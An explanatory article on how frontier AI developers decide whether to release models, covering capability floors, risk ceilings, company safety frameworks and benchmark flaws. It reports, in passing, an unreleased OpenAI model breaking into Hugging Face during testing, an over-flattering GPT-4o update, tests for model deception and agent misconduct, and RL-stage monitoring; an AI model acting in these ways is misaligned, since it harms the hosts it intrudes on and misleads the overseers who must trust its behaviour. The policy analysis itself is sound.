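# Dual-threshold release gates for frontier AI models

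## What a dual-threshold release gate is

A dual-threshold release gate is a rule for deciding whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model may be released outside the company that built it. Both conditions must hold: the model is useful enough to be worth releasing, and the risk that remains after the company adds protections is low enough to accept. The name describes a pattern, and AI developers' policies may well not use the phrase.

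The rule applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI has used the term more narrowly, for highly capable models that might have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" (quoted in MediaNama, *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models*, 2023). The broader definition doesn't presume possible danger, which suits a rule meant partly to determine whether a model is dangerous.

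Developers can release a model to different degrees. In a general release, the developer makes the model available to the public or to any paying customer. In a restricted release, only approved users can access the model or certain of its functions. Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, is not release, although it has its own risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 2026, separates the stages by the protection each needs: sealed-off computing environments during research, tests of the model's behaviour and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misbehaviour at scale once outsiders have access. The gate applies at the step from internal use to outside access.

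The capability floor is the lowest level of useful performance at which a developer will release a model. The risk ceiling is the most risk that a developer or regulator will accept from a released model. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a classifier (a second program that screens requests and answers for signs of misuse), monitoring, or a limit on who gets access. The developer compares the ceiling with the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Some developers look mainly at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that posed by other available tools.

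### The rule and its four outcomes

In symbols, a developer releases a model only if

C ≥ c_min and R ≤ r_max

where C is the model's measured useful capability, c_min the capability floor, R the residual risk and r_max the risk ceiling. "Only if" is deliberate. A developer can still hold back a model that meets both limits, because it costs too much to run, say, or because a better one is nearly ready.

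R and C must both be measured on the model as users would receive it, with the safeguards switched on. Safeguards lower R, but they can also lower C. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, called it an open problem to make language models refuse harmful requests reliably without training them to refuse nearly all requests. A model that refuses nearly everything would stay under almost any ceiling on R but be useless. So a developer that measured C with the safeguards off and R with them on could meet both limits on paper with a product that misses the floor on C.

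R also depends on who can use the model. A model that is too risky to pass the gate for general release might still pass it for restricted release to a few dozen vetted security firms, if the risk of giving them access is tolerable.

The notation is tidier than practice, especially on the risk side. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and well-understood ways for aircraft to fail. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, makes this comparison and concedes that frontier AI has no such history to draw on, which makes numerical estimates of risk hard to trust. Developers have mostly fallen back on grades. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium"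 or lower on a four-step scale after mitigation, as MediaNama reported. In that version r_max was simply "medium". (OpenAI has since replaced it with a second version, and in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company was looking to change the framework again.)

When R can't be computed, someone has to argue for it, and one way to do so is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as a goal and as difficult to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

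With two limits there are four possible results.

| Useful capability | Residual risk | What the developer normally does |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the floor | At or below the ceiling | Releases the model generally |
| At or above the floor | Above the ceiling | Holds it back, adds safeguards and tests again, or offers a restricted release |
| Below the floor | At or below the ceiling | Trains it further, keeps it for research, or drops it |
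| Below the floor | Above the ceiling | Does not release it, and has little reason to pay for safeguards until the model is more useful |

The hard case is a model that is capable enough to release but too risky, because the developer gives up something that customers would buy. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the alarm that followed in Silicon Valley and Washington. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back later that year, is the clearest recent example. Models that fall below the capability floor seldom make news, since a company gains little by announcing a model it does not think is worth selling.

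### Capability thresholds and capability floors

In published policies, a "capability threshold" is a level of dangerous capability at which a safety framework requires more safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The term does not mean a capability floor, which is a level a model must reach before release.

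Meeting a capability threshold can easily be mistaken for passing a test, since that is what meeting a threshold means in most contexts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". This meant that Astra, given the right tools and access, could discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Meeting the threshold gave OpenAI new duties.

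Lawmakers use "threshold" in the same sense. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI define tiers of systemic risk in terms of model capabilities.

A capability threshold is different from the risk ceiling. A model can cross a capability threshold and still be released if its safeguards reduce the residual risk enough. The developer usually starts by testing the model for a dangerous ability. If the model falls short of the threshold, it needs no extra safeguards for that danger. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds the safeguards its framework prescribes, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The ceiling applies only to this last judgement. Companies word the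 ceiling loosely. Anthropic's safeguards are meant to bring risk to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI holds back a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Both phrases appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, which introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

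The confusion has some basis, because one ability can count toward both limits. Skill at finding software flaws is commercially valuable to a company repairing its own systems, but an intruder needs the same skill. Training that raises C above the floor can therefore also push a model past a capability threshold. This is a large part of why both limits so often apply at once to frontier models, and why the result depends so much on safeguards that distinguish defenders from intruders.

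The gate sets a lower bound on capability, C, but no upper bound. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would put an upper bound on C.

### Drug approval and if-then commitments

The older precedent for a two-sided gate is American drug law, which added its two requirements a generation apart. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), a history for the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how manufacturers could at first sell a medicine without submitting anything beforehand. Then 107 people died from a poisonous ingredient in Elixir Sulfanilamide, and in 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they marketed it.

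That requirement limited harm but set no minimum benefit, so a medicine that did neither harm nor good could satisfy it, and many evidently did. Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre when Meadows wrote, told her that before 1962 many drugs on the market were ineffective for their labelled uses. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required firms to also provide substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. The amendments followed a safety scare over thalidomide, a sleeping pill that an FDA medical officer had kept off the American market. The drug was associated with thousands of malformed births in Western Europe, and the publicity gave Congress the opportunity to act. According to FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, the new law also required the agency to assess the efficacy of every drug introduced since 1938.

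The current federal rule on new drug applications, eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA*, treats safety and effectiveness as separate requirements. It lists the grounds on which the FDA may refuse a drug, any one of which is enough. These include test results that fail to show the drug is safe and a lack of substantial evidence that it does what its maker claims. A dual-threshold release gate has the same structure, so failing either threshold is enough to block a model's release.

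The gate differs from drug approval in its risk ceiling. All drugs can have adverse effects, so the FDA does not require them to be free of risk. Under FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), showing that a product is safe means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency may accept more risk where patients have no other treatment, and it is likely to tolerate less where safer treatments exist or where healthy people will take the product. A cancer drug can be approved with side effects that would keep a headache pill off the market. In effect, the ceiling for a drug rises with its benefit, whereas r_max in the strict gate defined above stays fixed however high C is.

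Another difference is who decides. Since 1962 the FDA has had to expressly approve each drug, whereas under the 1938 act an application took effect automatically if the agency did not act in time. No American official has that power over AI models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public reported that the order disclaims any authority to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

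The more direct source of the AI practice is the if-then commitment. Karnofsky, who helped with the idea's early development in 2023, describes its form in his Carnegie Endowment primer: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. In his worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give the actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Under Y, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or store its weights.

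Part of the appeal was political, because the approach could win support both from people who expected dangerous capabilities soon, hoping for early safeguards, and from people who thought the danger was remote, expecting to pay for little more than some tests. Companies adopted it fairly quickly. The first company policy of this type appeared in September 2023, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own, and METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

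An if-then commitment sets no minimum for usefulness, so a model with neither dangerous nor useful abilities satisfies it. The US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, on which Anthropic loosely modeled its own policy, also set no such minimum because they are a system for containing hazards.

### What developers put in writing

Published frameworks mostly set the ceiling on risk and leave the floor on usefulness to product teams. METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve policies, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment or development, and arrangements for testing and oversight. A minimum level of usefulness is not among the nine. All twelve policies contain deployment safeguards, and nine of the policies set conditions for halting a planned deployment. The Frontier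 Model Forum describes four types of threshold, based on computing power, risk, capability and outcomes, and all four mark points of possible danger.

An exception would most likely appear in the policies of xAI and Magic, which METR singles out for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks, but neither policy, as described, sets a floor. xAI presents its numbers as tools for managing the safety of its models, and Magic's capability levels are those that would require strong mitigations. On this evidence, no developer states both limits in one document. This is not conclusive, because a comparison of common elements could miss a clause found in only one company's policy, and the evidence covers policies as of the end of 2025.

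Companies still apply floors without writing them down, as when one trains a model, finds it no better than the one already on sale and shelves it. They probably leave the floor unwritten because a weak model mainly hurts the company that sells it, and customers can try it and leave, while the harms that safety frameworks address fall on people who never chose to use the product. Patients before 1962 were in a worse position than software customers, because someone who takes a pill and recovers cannot easily tell whether the pill caused the recovery. However, a company can lower an unwritten floor just before a launch without anyone outside being able to tell.

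## How the capability floor is set

Developers seldom write the floor down, so outsiders have to infer it from launch documents, executives' remarks and what employees tell reporters. This evidence shows fairly well what a developer compares a new model with, but rarely how big a lead the developer wanted before release.

### What developers compare

Setting the capability floor usually starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares the small, fast model that Google released in May 2026 with two earlier Gemini models and rivals from Anthropic and OpenAI, listing their scores in areas such as reasoning, coding and tool use.

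The two comparisons imply two floors. A model must score at least d above its predecessor (S_new ≥ S_old + d), where d is the smallest gain that justifies a launch. It must also score no more than g below a rival (S_new ≥ S_rival − g), where g is the gap that customers will tolerate, perhaps because the model is cheaper. Launch tables list the scores but not d or g. The second floor rises whenever a competitor releases a better model, so a model that would have passed in March can fail in June.

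A higher average can hide regressions, which are tasks on which the new model does worse than the old one, so developers look for these too. Regressions in price are easy to miss. In *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, Shao (2026) describes a finding by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task than version 3.7 when both reasoned at a high setting. Google charged the same for each token (the unit of text used for billing), but the newer model produced more tokens and took more turns to finish.

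Cost can also distinguish models with similar scores. On DeepSWE, a test of whether a model can turn a short request into a working change to existing software, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of runs, but Gemini cost an average of $2.36 per task and Opus $11.84. A developer that looked only at scores would miss this difference, which would matter to a customer with thousands of routine tasks.

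Staff normally use a model before customers do. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in May that Google was using the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro internally and still refining it, according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here*. Employees' choices among rival models are better evidence than an executive's endorsement. In Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026), people familiar with the matter said that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, because rival tools worked better. Some xAI staff were coding with Claude. Musk had conceded a month earlier that Grok was "currently behind in coding", according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up*. Engineers aren't typical of the public, though. They can judge a model's code, but they're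 less likely to notice that it has become worse at explaining a pension form.

Live tests reach a wider group. The developer sends a random share of requests to the new model and the rest to the old one, then compares how often users rate an answer well, rephrase the question or give up. Public sites such as Arena, where people compare models' answers, offer a rougher version. Gemini 3.5 Pro appeared on Arena in July, and a user's screenshot showed that it had gone after 30 minutes, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The weakness of live tests is that users reward answers they enjoy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, though users in trials had seemed to like it.

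### Models that fell short

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is an example of a model held back by comparison with its developer's earlier models. Meta previewed it in April 2025 as "one of the smartest LLMs in the world". A month later the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers were struggling to improve the model and that staff questioned whether its gains over earlier versions justified a public release. According to RTÉ's summary of that report, the internal release target moved from April to June, then to autumn or later.

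Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model Behemoth says WSJ* adds that training problems had held back performance, which explains why the model was weak but isn't a separate reason to delay it. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Delays Rollout of Behemoth AI Model Amid Performance Concerns*, the Journal's sources also described a worry that Behemoth would not live up to Meta's public statements. Meta had raised its own capability floor by praising the model in April. All of this rests on unnamed sources. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so it had no official delay to explain.

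Meta's next delayed model, code-named Avocado, reportedly passed the first comparison and failed the second. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, the New York Times reported in March 2026 that Avocado had beaten Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5 in internal tests but could not match Gemini 3.0. Meta moved the release from mid-March to May at the earliest, and its leaders discussed licensing Gemini for a while. A separate source told Reuters much the same about performance. In a statement to Reuters, carried by The American Bazaar, Meta's spokesperson said the next model "will be good" and would show the company's "rapid trajectory", but neither confirmed the weakness nor gave another reason for the delay. If Meta had expected the model to lead, it would probably have talked about the model itself instead of the trajectory.

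The causes of Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay are harder to separate. In May, Google wrote in *Gemini 3.5* that it was "hard at work" on the model, and Pichai promised it for June. In early September, the company's website still listed it as "coming soon". Press reports point mainly to performance. Bloomberg reported that Google had spent extra time on the model's coding, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had discarded internal candidates because they were not enough of an improvement over Flash.

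Pro costs more to run than Flash, so it has to be clearly better to be worth offering. Google released four Flash models between May and early September, and each improvement to Flash raised the capability floor for Pro.

Reporters also found causes of the delay that had little to do with the model's quality. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* relays Bloomberg's account from current and former employees, who blamed layers of stakeholders and overlapping coding projects in different divisions. Changes to Pro also take more computing capacity than changes to Flash, and Google has said that its supply is constrained. These obstacles could slow any model down, but they don't explain why Google discarded finished candidates. Google's spokesperson said the company was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and was "productively engaged with the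 U.S. government on model testing", which doesn't rule out a safety reason but doesn't give one either. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis suggested, as its own interpretation rather than an announcement, that Google might have shelved the model altogether, according to IT之家.

Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said in September that Grok 4.8 was about to finish its initial training. On 10 November it was still in reinforcement learning, a later stage that uses feedback to improve a model's responses. Asked how it compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk replied "Not as good", and he called Grok 4.8 "not yet incredible", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*.

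Musk attributed the wait to engineering and data work rather than weak performance. In a post quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, he said that engineers had rewritten the software for reinforcement learning and for running the model, "which took some extra time", and that the data for teaching the model to follow instructions had needed a lot of cleaning. He also planned a "soft rollout" to some users that week to "see how it goes". The floor for a limited release was therefore evidently well below Opus 5.5.

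Other xAI dates slipped too, with less explanation. Musk promised in June to release a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, but Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* reported in September that xAI had not kept that pace. Grok 5 had already missed a launch planned for the end of 2025, according to R&D World. A missed date shows only that the developer had nothing it wanted to release by then, and ambitious dates are easy to miss, so these delays are not good evidence that a model failed a capability floor.

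### One delay, two thresholds

In the summer of 2025, a month after a first delay, OpenAI again postponed the release of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI needed time for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". That reason concerns the risk ceiling. Aidan Clark, who led the team, wrote that its bar was high and that it wanted to release "a model we're proud of along every axis". Silicon UK quotes both and adds that OpenAI was reportedly aiming to beat other open models on performance.

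"Every axis" plausibly covers usefulness as well as safety, so the two men may have been describing one decision in which both limits applied. Outsiders can't tell which limit was binding that week. Altman's explanation deserves some credence because he is right about weights, and an open release calls for more caution than a service that OpenAI can switch off. But a company looks better delaying for safety than because its model is mediocre, so a safety explanation without test results is weak evidence that the model had reached its capability floor.

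If the capability floor depends on rival models, a model that met it before extra months of safety testing may no longer meet it afterward, because competitors may have released stronger open models in the meantime. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025.

### When the benchmark is wrong

A capability floor is only as reliable as the measurements behind it, and SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used measures of coding ability, turned out to be poor. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems,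 and concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. A programmer who solved every problem correctly could therefore lose 16 points, and possibly more, since the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Faulty tests lower scores, but a model that saw the problems in training can score higher by recalling fixes it could not have worked out. These errors won't cancel exactly, and their sizes can differ between models.

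A developer might require a new model to beat its predecessor by three points. With 500 problems and a true success rate of 75%, chance alone can move a score by nearly four points in either direction, at 95% confidence. If the newer model has also seen more of the problems in training, it can pass without being any more useful, which the floor was meant to prevent. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems, later in 2026, so moving to a newer benchmark did not remove the need to check it.

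Developers have some influence over their models' scores, even on a sound benchmark. Anthropic reported 66.4% for Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Opus ran at a higher effort setting. IBTimes UK rightly warns that the figures don't establish which model is better. A developer that wanted a dependable floor would fix the settings before testing, keep some of its tasks private and check that benchmark results agree with performance in live use.

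### Does the market already enforce a floor?

The argument against a written capability floor is that companies don't need one, because competition already gives them reason to hold back weak models. No regulator told Meta to hold back Avocado or Google to discard versions of 3.5 Pro. Companies also want to avoid embarrassment. When Meta's new model overtook all of Google's on a prominent index in September, Meta's AI chief posted "gemini who?". The argument seems largely right for products that customers can compare and stop using. Grok 4.8 isn't a counterexample, since a model that is weaker than the best can still be worth buying if it is fast or cheap.

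The argument is less convincing where users don't choose the model. Google put Gemini 3.5 Flash into its search engine's AI Mode the day it announced the model, and people searching for a bus timetable are unlikely to be comparing AI vendors. Companies also face market pressure to release on time. One that has missed a promised June date for its flagship has a reason to lower an unwritten floor in July, although Google did not do so, according to the Journal.

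One argument for a capability floor is that a gate with only a ceiling may let through a nearly useless model with R just below r_max, exposing the public to that risk for little gain. The logic is sound, but the case is probably rare. Models that are poor at useful work tend to be poor at dangerous work too, and one that merely repeats what others offer adds about as little marginal risk as benefit. The argument is strongest for open-weight models. Ordinary users may get better answers from a commercial service, while a criminal may prefer the weaker open model because no company monitors its use. Such a model can add risk with little benefit, so a required minimum of benefit would help.

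Unreliability is a stronger reason for a rule because it can itself be a hazard. If an AI agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finishes without a mistake in only 37% of attempts (0.99 to the power of 100). A buyer who tries a few short tasks may never notice the problem, and the mistakes can harm the buyer's customers, who had no say in the purchase.

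A complete risk assessment would count harm of that kind in R. But developers' safety frameworks concentrate on severe harms, so an agent that corrupts payroll records without anyone noticing could pass the framework's tests and still score well on a benchmark. A written minimum for reliability, set separately for each use and higher where errors are hard to reverse, would cover that gap while still letting companies sell a model that is only mediocre.

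## How the risk ceiling is set

Developers seldom express the risk ceiling as a number, and policies that share words such as "critical" and "severe" can block quite different things.

### Limits on probability and severity

The most direct kind of ceiling sets a severity of harm and the highest acceptable probability of harm that bad or worse. In symbols,

P(harm ≥ S) ≤ p

where S might be 1,000 deaths and p one in 10,000 per year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold and give examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits. It treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and a risk below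 one in a million as broadly acceptable, which leaves a band between them for judgement.

A limit set by a single probability and death toll ignores how far a disaster exceeds that toll. For example, a rule that allows a 0.1% chance of at least 1,000 deaths treats a disaster that would kill 1,000 people the same as one that would kill a million. A limit on expected deaths would distinguish the two, since at a 0.1% chance they amount to one expected death and 1,000. But it would treat one certain death the same as a 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths. A regulator can avoid both problems by setting several limits, with a lower probability p for each higher death toll S.

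OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a severity S for its risk threshold but no probability p. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. California and New York set S far lower in their definitions of catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

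Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting the risk of a model it wants to sell, and helps it spend consistently on safety across different dangers. But nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, and a firm limit rewards low estimates. Someone must also weigh possible harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to do so. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

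Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to estimate how much harm AI would add through cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiplied attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracted the harm that would occur without AI. Starting from an estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime losses worldwide, they calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would mean cutting effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 68).

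The 1.5% figure is much less certain than it looks. The $500 billion estimate of cybercrime losses has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose the other inputs themselves, including how much each form of restricted access reduces exposure, and they gave no credit for defenders' use of the same model. They also compared a yearly total with a legal trigger meant for a single incident. They acknowledge these limits and treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test. Their claim that exposure under public access exceeds $1 billion is firmer. It holds across the whole range of cybercrime losses, and about $18 billion of exposure would remain even if defenders completely cancelled the gains in low-skill crime, but it depends on the researchers' other assumptions.

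The same researchers give no figure for biological weapons because the evidence is too limited. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of completing each. AI models mostly help with information, so physical obstacles at other stages can keep the overall chance low. But an attacker may have several ways past one obstacle. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27% (1 − 0.9³), so an estimate based on a single route would understate the risk. Existing AI tests focus on the informational stages, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how much a model helps with the later ones.

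### How a risk level fixes the controls

A capability threshold avoids some of this difficulty by replacing an estimate of harm with a test of what the model can do. Its weakness is that a list of the safeguards it triggers doesn't show how much risk they remove.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes measuring both danger, with key risk indicators such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and how well the safeguards work, with key control indicators such as the share of attacks they stop. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed, and then uses a model of how harm could occur to relate that tolerance to the two indicators. The tolerance and the value of the risk indicator together determine the minimum level of control.

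A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let u be the yearly probability of a disaster at a given risk-indicator level without safeguards, c the fraction of that risk that safeguards remove, and T the tolerance. The residual risk is u(1 − c), and it must not exceed T. Rearranging gives

c ≥ 1 − T/u

If the risk ceiling T is 1% and a model would create a 4% risk without safeguards, the safeguards must remove at least 75% of that risk. If the next model would create a 20% risk, they must remove at least 95%. A developer whose best safeguards remove only 90% can't release the second model under the rule, because a 2% risk would remain. It could release only models whose risk without safeguards is 10% or less.

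Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the gravest dangers, so in practice c is often more or less fixed. The developer then has to limit capability to stay within its risk tolerance, which is hard to reconcile with a capability floor that rises whenever a rival improves. Campos and colleagues want a developer to pause development if it cannot reach the required level of control. This is stricter than the approach of Koessler and colleagues, who think risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them.

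The calculation works only if the control indicator measures the reduction in risk. The share of harmful requests that a safeguard blocks is easier to measure, but entering it as c assumes that each attacker tries only once. If a safeguard blocks 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Suspending suspicious accounts would reduce that chance.

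The risk indicator needs a similar link to real harm. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking task a model would have to complete to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company. A developer could then link a test score to a consequence, although the consequence would still be an expert's estimate.

An OpenAI rule from August 2026 comes close to this pairing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now requires new monitoring during reinforcement learning for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing required. The minimum capability is a rough risk indicator, and the time to an alert is a control indicator, but no stated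 tolerance shows why 30 minutes is fast enough.

The rule followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company wasn't running this monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that gets the risk indicator wrong may fail to turn on even a good safeguard.

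### Outcomes and behaviour

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of a policy first published in 2025, starts with disasters to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. Meta writes threat scenarios that could lead to these disasters, then asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, meaning that the model would be a material factor. If it could, Meta rates the model High. The advantage is that the list of disasters can stay much the same while models and their tests change.

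For cybersecurity, Meta tests this by starting with simple hacking exercises and giving the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves less than 75% in every category stays at "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and won't proceed with the planned deployment until it has run more realistic tests. This threshold is fairly easy to reach. If every exercise were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model would need to succeed on only about 13% of single attempts.

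The High rating depends on harder tasks, such as breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, or writing a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

When Meta revised the policy in April 2026, it widened the criteria for restricting a model but relaxed the restrictions themselves. The main test had been whether a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, so a model that merely helped could pass. Now substantial help is enough to trigger restrictions. Meta also changed the prescribed action for a High model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for a Critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". More models should now need safeguards, and none faces an outright ban. Whether this raised or lowered the risk ceiling depends on how strictly Meta judges its own safeguards.

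Meta gives some numbers for that judgement. On BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests that could help someone make biological weapons, at least 80% of responses must be refusals or otherwise safe. Under a typical set of attacks designed to defeat the safeguards, the minimum is 40%, so up to 60% of responses could be unsafe, far from the 95% control in the example above. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models. Meeting the minimums isn't enough to pass, because Meta also requires strong additional evidence that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

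Some developers add a behavioural ceiling, a maximum rate of deception or unauthorised action, because limits on misuse do little about a model that misbehaves on its own. Meta's examples are a score of at least 40% on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment, which tests for harmful behaviour by models acting as agents. These thresholds apply once a model has certain capabilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more.

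The 50% limit on misbehaviour applies to tests, which usually put models in situations designed to provoke misconduct, so a 50% failure rate doesn't mean that half of ordinary tasks would go wrong. A low failure rate is also weak evidence about ordinary use until someone establishes how test results relate to it. Meta treats the results as one part of a broader assessment and expects to revise the limits.

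### What each policy blocks

The table gives the main rules in each developer's framework. Some frameworks have further thresholds for other dangers.

| Developer and version | Ceiling | What it blocks | What lifts the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | External release; for cybersecurity, also large-scale internal use | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
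| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | Further development, and therefore release | Safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI had not yet written |
| Anthropic, version 3.2, April 2026 | Thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons | No test score blocks release by itself | A compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the chance of catastrophe |
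| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Enough help to attackers to add expected harm "at severe scale" | External release | Internal approval of a safety case |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | High | Release | Tested safeguards that reduce risk to moderate or lower |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Critical | Release and further development | The same for release; for development, catastrophic risk within "acceptable levels" |
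| xAI, August 2025 | Numerical limits on test results | Release of a model that answers at least 1 in 20 restricted queries, or is dishonest in at least half of cases on MASK | Results below both limits |

OpenAI's Critical level is the strictest on paper, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release with stronger protections and called it the company's most capable broadly deployed model. The Critical level delayed some work and forced OpenAI to add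 safeguards, but it did not prevent the release.

OpenAI's rules also vary by danger. Under the 2025 framework, if a model is rated High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, the only specific requirement is better security. At the Critical level, the model can carry out AI research by itself or has cut the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024. OpenAI must then halt development until it has written adequate standards.

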